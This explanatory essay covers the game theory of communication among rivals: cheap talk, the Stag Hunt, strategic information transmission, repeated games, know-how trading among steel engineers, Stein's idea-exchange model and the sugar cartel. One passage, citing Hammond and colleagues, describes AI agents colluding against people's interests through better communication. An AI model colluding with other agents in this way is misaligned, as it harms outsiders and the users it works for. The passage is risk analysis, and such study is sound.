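# Communication among competing agents: why rivals gain from talking and what it means for AI systems

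## How messages can change what competing agents do

Competitors often communicate. Engineers at rival firms trade technical advice, members of a cartel report their sales to one another, and AI systems that work for different owners can exchange text during a negotiation or a shared task. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze whether this communication changes what anyone does and, if so, who gains.

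An agent is a person, firm or AI system that chooses actions and receives a payoff, which is a number representing how good an outcome is for that agent. A strategy is an agent's complete plan of action. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A channel is any means by which one agent can send messages to another, whether or not the designers intended it.

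Competition in this sense includes more than games like chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling turned game theory's attention away from such games. According to the background paper for the Nobel Prize he shared with Robert Aumann (2005), he stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. If two agents' interests are exactly opposed, talking can't help either of them, because any information the listener could use to gain an advantage would hurt the speaker. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, states that in every equilibrium of such a game, both sides get what they would have got if the listener had ignored every word. Talking may still help the two agents if the game includes a third party.

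### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the usual story, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for confessing, whether or not the other confesses. A common set of payoffs is as follows (A's comes first in each cell).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
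| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 1 when both could have got 3 by cooperating.

The Stag Hunt looks similar and works quite differently. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and rabbits, which one hunter can catch alone. Aumann gave it these payoffs:

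| | B hunts stag | B hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The Stag Hunt has two equilibria. If B hunts stag, A does best by joining in (9 against 8), and if B hunts rabbits, A does best with rabbits too (7 against 0). Both do better if they both hunt stag, but hunting rabbits is safer. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's hunting stag. A's expected payoff is 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from hunting rabbits, so stag is better only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who is 80% confident that the other will hunt stag should still hunt rabbits. In *The Stag Hunt* (2004), the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains that individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while in the Stag Hunt the rational choice depends on what one believes the other will do. A message might change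 that choice by changing the belief.

### When cheap talk is believable

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked directly. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that these messages can still matter because the listener's response to them affects payoffs, and a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests loses when the listener makes a mistake. They call it a verbal confusion to conclude that the messages are worthless because lying carries no direct penalty.

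Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has one job that suits someone of high ability and another that suits someone of low ability. If Sally would be happiest in whichever job fits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the sender wants it believed only when it is true, as Sally does in the first case but not the second.

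A statement about what the speaker plans to do must also be what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that once the listener believes it, the speaker gains by carrying it out. For example, Susan and Roberto want to dine together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2". Her message is self-signaling because she would not want Roberto to believe it if she were going elsewhere. It is also self-committing because if Roberto believes it, he will go to Eatery 2, which gives Susan a reason to go there herself. A statement that has both properties is highly credible.

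A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not credible for two reasons. The speaker wants the other side to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do, and has no reason to keep the promise whether or not the other side believes it. If two agents play the game once and care only about its payoffs, talking does not change what they do.

Cheap talk always has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker, knowing this, says things at random. Rationality alone does not rule this out, even where honesty would suit both sides. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd among people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This is an assumption about how people use language, not a theorem, so whether it also holds for AI systems is an empirical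 question.

### Aumann's objection, and what happened when people played

The Stag Hunt falls between the restaurant game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. When A says "I will hunt stag", the message is self-committing, because if B believes it and hunts stag, A gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the message is not self-signaling. If A has privately decided to hunt rabbits, A gets 8 when B hunts stag and 7 when B does not, so A still wants B to hunt stag and would send the same message. Aumann concluded that B therefore learns nothing from it, and that even an explicit agreement to hunt stag gives neither side a reason to expect the other to hunt stag.

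Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of the argument but do not accept its conclusion. They suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. Farrell had earlier suggested that much depends on whether A decides what to hunt before or after it speaks. If A has already settled on rabbits when it chooses its words, Aumann is right. If A speaks first, it will then hunt stag, because that is its best choice given that B probably believed the message.

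Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds the students faced a new, anonymous partner, and one of the two marked an intended move on a slip of paper. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players chose the cooperative action in 86% of pairs, compared with 17% without messages. Charness then used slightly milder payoffs and had senders fix their action before writing the message, which everyone knew. Joint cooperation was 38%, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% with no message at all. The 38% is an average across six groups, of which two cooperated almost throughout, two quickly collapsed into the safe choice, and two were still mixed at the end.

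Charness ran a Prisoner's Dilemma to check whether the students had simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative, and both players cooperated in only 2% of pairs. So people were willing to break a written promise when they gained by it, and their partners expected them to.

Other evidence supports Aumann's argument more. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages at once. As Charness reports their results, players announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. The experimenters also tested payoffs that removed the motive Aumann identified, by making a player who chose the safe action indifferent to what the other did. The cooperative share then rose to 77%. Charness later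 used their original payoffs but let only one player send a message, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. Nobody has established which difference between the two experiments matters (one message or two, paper or computer, Barcelona students or others). These results suggest that Aumann found a real weakness in such agreements, which sometimes breaks them but often does not.

### How much a biased sender can convey

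So far we have treated messages as either credible or not. Usually the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, and the question is how much information the speaker will convey. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel answered it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which most later work on cheap talk builds on.

Suppose a sales manager knows how strong demand will be, and a factory has to decide how much to make. Demand is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The factory picks an output a and loses (θ − a)², so its ideal output is θ. The manager loses (θ + b − a)², so the manager's ideal output is θ + b, a little more than demand warrants. Both sides know b, the manager's bias.

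The manager cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the factory believed the figure, the manager would add b to it. If the factory subtracted b to compensate, the manager would add 2b, and so on. The manager can still convey some information with vaguer messages. Suppose there are only two, "low" for demand below some cutoff c and "high" for demand above it. On hearing "low", the factory knows only that demand lies between 0 and c, so its best output is the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high", it makes (1 + c)/2.

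For the arrangement to hold, a manager who sees demand of exactly c must not care which message to send. (Otherwise managers with demand just to one side of the cutoff would want to send the wrong one.) That manager's ideal output, c + b, must therefore lie exactly halfway between the two outputs on offer:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. A report of "low" leads to an output of 0.15 and "high" to one of 0.65. A manager who sees demand of 0.2 would ideally like an output of 0.3. Reporting "low" gives slightly too little, but exaggerating by reporting "high" gives far too much, so the manager honestly reports "low".

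With more than two messages, the same indifference condition applies at each cutoff and makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals therefore have lengths x, x + 4b and x + 8b, which must add up to 1, so x = (1 − 12b)/3. This is positive only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages. At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff ½ − 2b reaches zero and the "low" interval vanishes, so at that bias or above the manager can convey nothing. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages. Because the intervals lengthen, messages are vaguest at the high end, where the manager would like to push the factory.

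The factory and the manager both gain when the factory can learn something from the manager's messages, even though the manager has a motive to mislead. At b = 0.1, the factory's average loss falls from 1/12 (about 0.083) with no message to about 0.031 with two messages. The manager's average loss is always the factory's plus b², so it falls by the same amount, from about 0.093 to 0.041.

The theorem has held up, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one. Its limit applies to a setting with one sender, one number and one message, and richer settings can allow more communication. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that in some games a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has anything to reveal. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a channel that sometimes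 garbles messages can improve the outcome for almost every level of bias. A speaker with more than one thing to talk about can also often say something credible by comparing them. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to take either one, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for a single good. But the seller has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. Telling the buyer which one is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well.

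### Repeated play

Competitors rarely meet only once. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game many times, so what an agent does in one round can be rewarded or punished in a later one. Nash made this observation in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in comments on an experiment in which two colleagues of the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher played the game 100 times in a row. How much later rounds matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. δ can also be read as the probability that there will be a next round.

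Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both agents follow a rule that theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

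3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the one-round gain from cheating. The bottom is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff, so harsher punishment makes cooperation easier to sustain. The threat is believable because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. But it only works if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they do, they will defect in that round whatever happens earlier, so neither can threaten the other in the round before. They will therefore defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Real players often don't reason that far back, as Nash noted about the hundred-round experiment.

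Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it certain. Two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium. So before play starts each agent faces a choice between grim trigger and permanent defection, and that choice has the structure of a Stag Hunt, a point made in the forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. With δ = 0.8 the totals over the whole future are these:

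| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **A always defects** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

A should try cooperating if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 7 chance that B will too. At δ = 0.5, the minimum for cooperation to be an equilibrium, A would have to be certain that B will cooperate. Patience therefore makes cooperation an equilibrium and also lowers the confidence that agents need before they will attempt it.

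Aumann's objection also applies to collusion between firms. Suppose one of two rival producers says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin note that the offer is self-committing if the firms are patient, but that a firm planning to cheat would also make it, to benefit from one round of the rival's lower output. The offer would also be self-signaling if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never started. Farrell and Rabin still stop short of calling such offers harmless, citing laboratory evidence and antitrust law.

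Repeated games can also have equilibria other than constant cooperation and permanent defection. By the folk theorem, if agents are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game, so long as the game can produce it and each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the game above, one equilibrium for patient agents has B always cooperating while A defects every third round. A then averages 3.67 and B averages 2, which B accepts because it would otherwise get 1. Rasmusen (1992) showed that the theory rules out almost no pattern of behavior over any finite stretch of such a game.

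When a game has several equilibria, competing agents can use messages to settle on one, though they may prefer different ones. Agents that aim at different equilibria can end up punishing each other for breaking rules the other never accepted. If only one agent can speak, it names the equilibrium it prefers and the other goes along. If both speak at once, they may name different equilibria and still have no agreement. In experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues, messages from one side worked much better than messages from both in a game where the players preferred different equilibria. Messages from both sides worked better in a Stag Hunt variant, where the players preferred the same equilibrium. They reached the better outcome in 0% of cases without messages, 53% with messages from one side and 90% with messages from both.

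### What talk can supply, and who pays for it

Messages can help competing agents share information, agree on one equilibrium, detect cheating, and divide work. The information can be facts about the world, such as the manager's knowledge of demand, or ideas. Rivals may exchange ideas because each needs the other's reply to get further, as in a model by the economist Jeremy Stein.

Detection matters because grim trigger depends on each agent seeing what the other did, and often it can't. Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own noisy signal of what the others did. A firm that loses customers therefore cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell, but comparing reports with other firms can help it work out which happened.

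Rivals in a race can both gain by dividing the work. Suppose a prize lies in one of ten boxes, two rivals can each open five, and they split the prize if both find it. If each picks boxes at random, they miss the prize a quarter of the time, and each wins 0.375 of it on average. If they open five different boxes each, they always find it, and each wins 0.5 on average. The announcement "I'll take the first five" is fully credible even between rivals, because a speaker who secretly planned to open the other five would send the listener to those same boxes.

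Collusion is coordination that benefits its members but harms outsiders or breaks the rules set for the members. Two producers who agree to cut output are colluding because their customers pay higher prices, whereas cooperation in the box race harms no outsider. The members may face the same game, with identical payoffs, in both cases, so an observer cannot distinguish cooperation from collusion by the members' payoffs alone.

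Competitors can keep prices high without exchanging messages, and the effect of a message depends on the market. *Communication Among Competitors* (Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield, 1997) describes two identical gas stations on opposite corners of an intersection, with prices on large electronic signs. Neither gains by cutting its price, because the other will match the cut before any customers have moved. Both can end up charging what a monopolist would without communicating. This is tacit collusion, which agents reach by watching and reacting to each other's actions. Talk adds little to it here, since each station can already see the other's prices, and a conversation about next year's demand might even help customers by improving the stations' planning. In a market where prices are secret, the same conversation could make high prices possible. Carlton and colleagues therefore want courts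 to ask how a given exchange affected prices and output in its own market, except where rivals have plainly met to fix prices. They would consider whether customers also receive the information, whether it concerns the past or the future, and whether the exchange is repeated.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of AI agents along similar lines. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, like two diners who want to meet but go to different restaurants. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, as in a market. Better communication between the agents is a natural remedy for miscoordination and sometimes for conflict, but it can also make collusion easier. Hammond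 and colleagues add that making each AI system faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also observed in early 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation. A test with only one agent cannot reveal any of the three failures.

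## Steel engineers who shared know-how with rival firms

In the 1980s, engineers at American steel companies regularly gave technical advice to engineers at competing companies. They worked for minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore. About 40 US firms ran minimills at the time, and many competed for the same customers. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel describes interviews, mostly by telephone, with managers at 11 steelmakers. He picked the four largest minimill firms and randomly selected six others. He then added Quanex, a Houston company, because people at other firms had told him it behaved differently.

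Managers at all ten firms first picked for the study said they traded know-how about their production processes. Quanex, a firm outside that first group, did not. Some of the ten traded with plants that competed with them directly. Others tried to avoid doing so, though they knew anyone they helped might pass the information on to a rival.

### How the trading worked

Engineers met at conferences and remembered who seemed to know what. An engineer with a problem would later phone one of these contacts, who might work for a competitor. The contact first judged how much the answer mattered to their own firm. They withheld anything vital, but shared what was merely useful if the caller seemed likely to be helpful one day. Some firms went much further, training competitors' workers free of charge and sending their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

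A person who received help felt a strong obligation to return it, though nobody kept a record of these favors or insisted on getting something back at once. Managers could explain in detail which firms were worth dealing with. A manager at Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows". An engineer could tell from a caller's questions whether the caller knew enough to be useful later. Individual trades could be very unequal, but von Hippel thinks they probably came out roughly even over many exchanges.

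Engineers could give away valuable know-how in a bad trade. One minimill had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and it earned an extra $140 on every ton. For comparison, a typical minimill spent about $284 to make a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

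It also matters to the argument that the firm could keep the method secret for years. If know-how leaked no matter what a firm did, engineers would lose nothing by sharing it, and their sharing would need little explanation. Some know-how did leak, because equipment suppliers and customers toured the plants, and suppliers quickly noticed modified machines and told others about them. But managers believed they could protect know-how when they really wanted to, and Quanex, which allowed no visits, thought it had succeeded.

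### When trading pays

The explanation von Hippel proposes is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same firms play repeatedly. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a firm if both firms have it. If only one has it, it is worth an additional ΔR to that firm, because the firm now has an advantage over its rival. With R = 100 and ΔR = 40, the payoffs are these:

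| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 200, 200 | 100, 240 |
| **A withholds** | 240, 100 | 140, 140 |

Whatever B does, A gains 40 by withholding. But if both withhold, each ends up with 140 instead of 200. In general, each firm gets 2R if both share and R + ΔR if both withhold, so both do better by sharing when R is greater than ΔR. If exclusive possession were worth 140 instead of 40, each firm would get 240 if both withheld and 200 if both shared, so neither would have a reason to start sharing.

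A firm gains ΔR in one round by withholding, and the temptation payoff exceeds the punishment payoff by R. Under the grim trigger rule from the previous section, sharing can therefore last if the discount factor is at least ΔR/R, which is 0.4 here. As ΔR, the advantage from exclusive possession, approaches R, the firms need to care about the next exchange almost as much as about this one.

In this account, most know-how has a small ΔR because a competent rival could manage without it or work it out independently. Engineers at a maker of waferboard, a wood panel similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming. Competitors told them how to prevent this by controlling the moisture in the wood. Without that help, the engineers could have kept clearing the machine by hand or run their own experiments. A refusal would have slowed their firm down but not put it out of the market.

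The best evidence for the theory comes from aerospace engineers, who said that they normally exchanged know-how freely with rival firms but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching. After the award, they traded the same information they had just been withholding. Just before a competition, a rival didn't have time to find the answer independently, so keeping it secret could decide who won.

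Electric and gas utilities that serve different regions are at the other extreme, with ΔR close to zero. Their know-how is non-rival information, meaning it loses no value to its holder when others also have it, and they appeared to share it extensively.

This is suggestive, but nobody measured R or ΔR in any of these industries, and von Hippel calls his evidence anecdotal. It is also easy to judge know-how unimportant after seeing that a firm gave it away. Quanex fits the theory only loosely. It said that it had nothing to learn from minimills, though some minimills disputed this, and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal. In pilot interviews elsewhere, von Hippel found that know-how trading was common in some industries and almost absent in others, such as powdered metals, but he did not establish why.

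The engineers who trade know-how also have personal interests. Engineers who help people at other companies may improve their own chances of getting a job there. This need not hurt their employer, since nobody wants to hire a person known for giving away vital secrets, and top managers at the minimills generally knew about the trading and approved. Schrader, in *Informal technology transfer between firms*, surveyed 294 middle managers in the specialty steel and minimill industry about specific decisions to pass on information. The results supported the view that employees trade in ways that serve their firms' economic interests.

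Sharing among ironmakers may be much older. Between 1850 and 1875, firms in England's Cleveland district saved fuel by building taller furnaces and using hotter air blasts, and some published their designs and results. The economic historian Robert Allen called this collective invention, and found it puzzling that firms would help competitors who gave nothing back. Von Hippel suggests that the ironmakers were trading too, and published only what was no longer worth keeping secret. It would be hard to tell from written records which explanation is right.

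### Ideas that need a reply

An engineer who gets a rival's advice about a jammed machine can try it the same day without further discussion, and will return the favor later on some unrelated problem. Rivals who are developing a new idea, by contrast, can't yet tell whether each other's suggestions are any good. *Conversations Among Competitors* (Stein, 2007) showed that they may still be honest with each other if each needs the other's reply to make further progress.

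In the model, two rivals, A and B, take turns. A starts with an idea and chooses whether to tell B. If A does, B has a probability p of thinking of an improvement, and if B thinks of one, B chooses whether to tell A. The conversation continues until someone has no new idea or keeps one secret. The crucial assumption is that a player can have the next idea only after hearing the last one.

Stein illustrates this with an invented conversation between two traders. The first has noticed a company's bonds falling, apparently because investors have confused it with a similarly named company that is facing a debt-financed takeover. The second points out that the two companies may still have directors in common, so the takeover target might sell assets to the other company and leave it in debt as well. The first replies that this wouldn't happen if an outside bidder won. The second then thinks of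 a way to insure the bet against no such bidder appearing. They end up with a better trade than either could have designed alone, and each could have walked away at any point with the latest improvement.

Whether a player does better by walking away depends on how closely the two compete. Suppose ideas reduce the cost of making a product. Each firm has some customers to itself, and every idea raises its profit on those. The remaining share of its business, θ, comes from customers both firms serve. The firms undercut each other for these customers until only the one with lower costs makes a profit, which equals the difference in their costs.

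To keep the arithmetic simple, let every idea be worth 1. A player who has just had a new idea will profit from it on exclusive customers either way, so only two amounts matter for the decision:

- Silence keeps a lead of one idea, which is worth θ.
- Telling gives up the lead but may bring more ideas. There will be at least one more with probability p, at least two more with probability p², and so on. The expected number is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Both players will have these ideas, so they pay only on exclusive customers, and telling is worth (1 − θ)p/(1 − p).

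Telling is at least as good when (1 − θ)p ≥ θ(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ θ.

Suppose θ is 0.4. If p is 0.6, a player who tells can expect 1.5 more ideas, each worth 0.6, for a total of 0.9. Silence is worth only 0.4, so telling is better. If p is 0.3, the player can expect only about 0.43 more ideas, worth about 0.26 in total, so silence is better.

Stein's own condition is stricter, because he assumes that each idea is worth only a fraction β of the one before. If the latest idea is worth 1, telling it now brings an expected gain of pβ + (pβ)² + (pβ)³ + …, so pβ replaces p and the condition becomes pβ ≥ θ. With p = 0.6 and θ = 0.4, honesty is possible only if each idea is worth at least two-thirds of the last. The conversation can continue at β = 0.75, where pβ is 0.45, but at β = 0.6, pβ is 0.36 and each player would rather stay silent. The condition is the same however long they have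 been talking, because the value of future ideas and the value of a one-idea lead shrink at the same rate.

In Stein's model, A and B exchange ideas honestly only if each needs the other's latest idea to produce the next one. Misleading B would then prevent B from producing anything A could use. If B could have the next idea without hearing A's, A would do best to pass on something useless and keep listening to B's honest reports. B would discover the lie only after the conversation had ended, when it was too late to retaliate. Stein proves that honest exchange is impossible in this case, even if the conversation has no fixed end. Steel engineers had less need for ideas to build on each other, because they could test advice quickly and stop helping anyone who misled them.

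Even if pβ exceeds θ, the players may not talk. If A expects B to keep any new idea secret, A loses its lead by telling B and gains nothing in return. Mutual silence is therefore always an equilibrium too. As in the Stag Hunt, each player will take the risk of talking only if it is confident enough that the other will talk too.

Some customers gain from honest conversation in this model, although it doesn't cover them directly. Customers whom either firm could supply pay a price equal to the higher of the two firms' costs, and sharing an idea lowers that cost. Customers with only one possible supplier pay the same as before. The effect on customers can be very different when sellers, such as the landlords discussed later, exchange market data.

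### Why the best ideas travel least

Stein then adds more firms in a line, each competing with its immediate neighbors. When A and B have finished, B can start a conversation with C, who knows nothing yet. B hopes that C will add something, just as A hoped that B would. But B has more to lose than A had, because A began by giving away a single idea and B must hand over everything that came out of the first conversation.

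Suppose each idea is worth 1 and A and B finished with k ideas. If B stays silent, it keeps a lead of k over C, which is worth θk. Talking to C is worth (1 − θ)p/(1 − p), as before. At θ = 0.4 and p = 0.6, talking is worth 0.9 and silence is worth 0.4k, so B will talk to C if the first conversation produced one or two ideas but not if it produced three. People therefore pass an idea along only if they haven't developed it far.

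In Stein's example with declining values (β = 0.95, θ = 0.1, p = 0.5), a firm starts a new conversation if it has six or fewer ideas to give away. On average, the first conversation produces two ideas, and six more conversations follow. If the firms are more able (p = 0.8), the first conversation produces five ideas on average, but only 4.25 more conversations follow. Stein concludes that information that reaches many competitors by word of mouth may be little better than gossip.

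Stein's model agrees with the steel managers, who said they held back whatever was vital, but the reason is slightly different. The managers withheld single pieces of know-how that were too valuable to trade. In the model, a firm withholds its accumulated ideas from a newcomer because together they are worth too much to exchange for one uncertain improvement, even if no single idea is especially valuable.

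### A known last round

Stein's players never know which round will be the last, since the conversation can continue whenever someone has another idea. If they did know, nobody would reveal an idea in that round, because no reply could come. The player in the round before would then expect no reply either, and so on back to A, who would keep even the first idea secret. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down in the same way when the players know which round is the last.

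People seldom behave this way. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) cites experiments on games with this structure and a known end. The first player ended the game immediately, as the theory predicts, in only 0.7% of games in one experiment and 3.9% in another with expert chess players.

The unraveling argument also fails for one kind of information, even among perfectly rational players. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, study rivals who each hold part of the answer to a question and want to be the first to act on it. When one learns the answer, the other loses. In their example, two journalists from competing publishers are trying to find out which factory polluted a river. Each has a short list of suspects, and both know that the guilty factory is the only one on both lists.

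Suppose each of two journalists gains 3 from a scoop, loses 1 from being scooped, and loses 10 from accusing the wrong factory. Neither will risk a guess. One journalist's gain from a scoop exceeds the other's loss, so their interests are not completely opposed, unlike those in the previous section, where talk was useless.

Suppose first that each journalist has two suspects, and the second journalist names one of hers to the first. Half the time that factory is also on his list, so he knows it is guilty and publishes. Otherwise he can't tell which of his own two is guilty, and does nothing. She infers from his silence that the factory she named is innocent, so her other suspect must be guilty, and she publishes. Ignoring the small loss from delay, her expected payoff is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, compared with zero if nobody ever speaks. She doesn't expect him to share information in return, but she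 learns from what he does. Blume and Park call this the screening motive.

Now suppose the first journalist has three suspects and the second still has two. He names one of his. The chance that it is the guilty factory is one in three, in which case she publishes and he loses 1. If she doesn't publish, she has two suspects and a reason to name one of them, as before. Her naming one gives him a one-in-three chance overall of a scoop, and in the remaining third of cases she gets it. His expected payoff is (−1 + 3 − 1)/3 = 1/3, which is still more than zero. He speaks because he expects her to answer, which is the quid pro quo motive.

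The last disclosure can't depend on a reply, so an exchange based only on the quid pro quo motive would unravel, as Stein's conversation does when its end is known. The screening motive prevents this by giving the last speaker a reason to speak, so every earlier speaker can count on an answer.

With longer lists, the journalists must reveal their suspects a few at a time. Someone who discloses a fraction f of the remaining names loses 1 with probability f and otherwise gains at most 3, so the expected payoff is negative if f is above three-quarters. A journalist with 128 suspects could reveal at most 96 at once, and would still have at least two undisclosed after three rounds. The less the rivals know at the start, the longer they may have to talk. In one equilibrium for lists of equal length, one journalist names a single suspect and they then take turns naming two. Blume and Park prove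 that sufficiently patient rivals can always continue until one of them finds the truth, provided that the gain from being first is more than twice the loss from being second.

The result depends on disclosures being evidence that the other side can trust. A journalist may withhold names but can't invent them. If the messages were cheap talk, a journalist with three suspects could name a factory that was not on the list, risking nothing and still drawing true names from the rival, so longer exchanges would break down. The final step would survive in the example with two suspects each, because there the speaker does better by telling the truth. The rivals also need to be fairly sure that their combined information gives the answer. And they must be able to name suspects instead of only ruling factories out, because the speaker learns nothing useful when a rival doesn't act on the news that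 a factory is innocent.

### Trading ideas in the laboratory

Ganglmair and colleagues tested Stein's model with 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas. The students played fund managers who could exchange investment ideas while competing for clients. A computer paired them anonymously and gave them new ideas at random. Any player who got an idea chose whether to share or conceal it. A match ended when a player did not get an idea or concealed one, and both players then moved to new partners. Students earned $19.30 on average, including a show-up fee and payment for a separate task about risk.

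The experimenters set θ at 0.375 and made each idea worth three-quarters of the one before. They varied each player's chance of having a new idea, setting it at either 50% or 90%. Before each decision, they asked the player how likely the other was to share the next idea if one came. This separates the two requirements for repaying a favor, having an idea to offer and being willing to share it, which Stein's p ≥ θ condition combines.

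If q is the probability that the rival will share a new idea, a self-interested player should share only if

q ≥ θ / [(1 − θ + β × own chance) × β × rival's chance].

The next table sets this threshold beside what the first player in each match expected and did.

| First player's chance of a new idea | Rival's chance of a new idea | Confidence needed | Average confidence | Shared the first idea |
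|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 43% | 77% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 62% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% | 77% | 49% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 56% | 59% |

As the model predicts, players shared more often when they had more to gain from a long conversation, although the difference between the last two rows is too small to be reliable. They also shared more than it predicted for selfish players. When both players had a 50% chance, a selfish player would share only if certain that the rival would too, but most players shared without being certain. Of the players in that treatment who put the probability of the rival sharing between a third and two-thirds, 64% shared. Players who said people were generally fair or trustworthy were no more likely to share than others, so the experiment doesn't explain the extra sharing.

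Even so, conversations ended well before the players ran out of ideas. With a 90% chance on both sides, matches averaged 5.6 ideas, compared with the ten they would have averaged if players had always shared.

A player's belief that the rival would share had a larger estimated effect on the player's own sharing than the rival's ability to come up with ideas. A player who thought the rival 10 percentage points more likely to share was 5.6 points more likely to share the first idea. A 10-point rise in the rival's chance of having an idea raised that likelihood by 3.5 points, and the same rise in the player's own chance raised it by 1.4. The theory uses only the product of ability and willingness, so whichever is lower should have the larger effect. The experimenters found instead that willingness mattered more in every combination they examined, and they conclude that reliable partners help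 an exchange more than talented ones.

That conclusion is less certain than the one about ability. The experimenters set the chances of having an idea, but the players estimated for themselves how willing others were to share, and they were not paid for accuracy. Players who already intended to share may have assumed that others would too, so the intention may have led to the estimate rather than the reverse. Each treatment also had only one session, with 24 to 28 students, so a peculiarity of one group could have affected the comparison.

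After an earlier partner had concealed an idea, a player was about 21 percentage points less likely to share with the next partner, who was usually a different person. Ganglmair and colleagues found this by comparing each player's decisions across matches, among players who sometimes shared their first idea and sometimes did not.

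## Sugar refiners who reported to one another

Steel engineers could quickly test whether a rival's advice worked. Firms that agree to keep prices high have a harder problem, because any of them can secretly break the agreement. American cane sugar refiners faced this problem in the 1920s, and from 1928 to 1936 they tried to solve it by reporting to one another through a trade association, the Sugar Institute.

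Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, used the record of the association's antitrust trial and the papers of Louis Place to reconstruct how the association worked. Place, vice president of the McCahan refinery, took notes on its meetings from January 1929 to July 1930. He wrote for about six colleagues, so the notes are fairly candid, but he had strong views on how the Institute should operate.

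The industry's fifteen firms had far too much capacity and all sold the same product. They competed by giving secret discounts to selected customers. In the 1880s, refiners had ended similar price wars by merging into a near-monopoly. Antitrust law now ruled that out, so fourteen of the fifteen firms formed the Institute instead.

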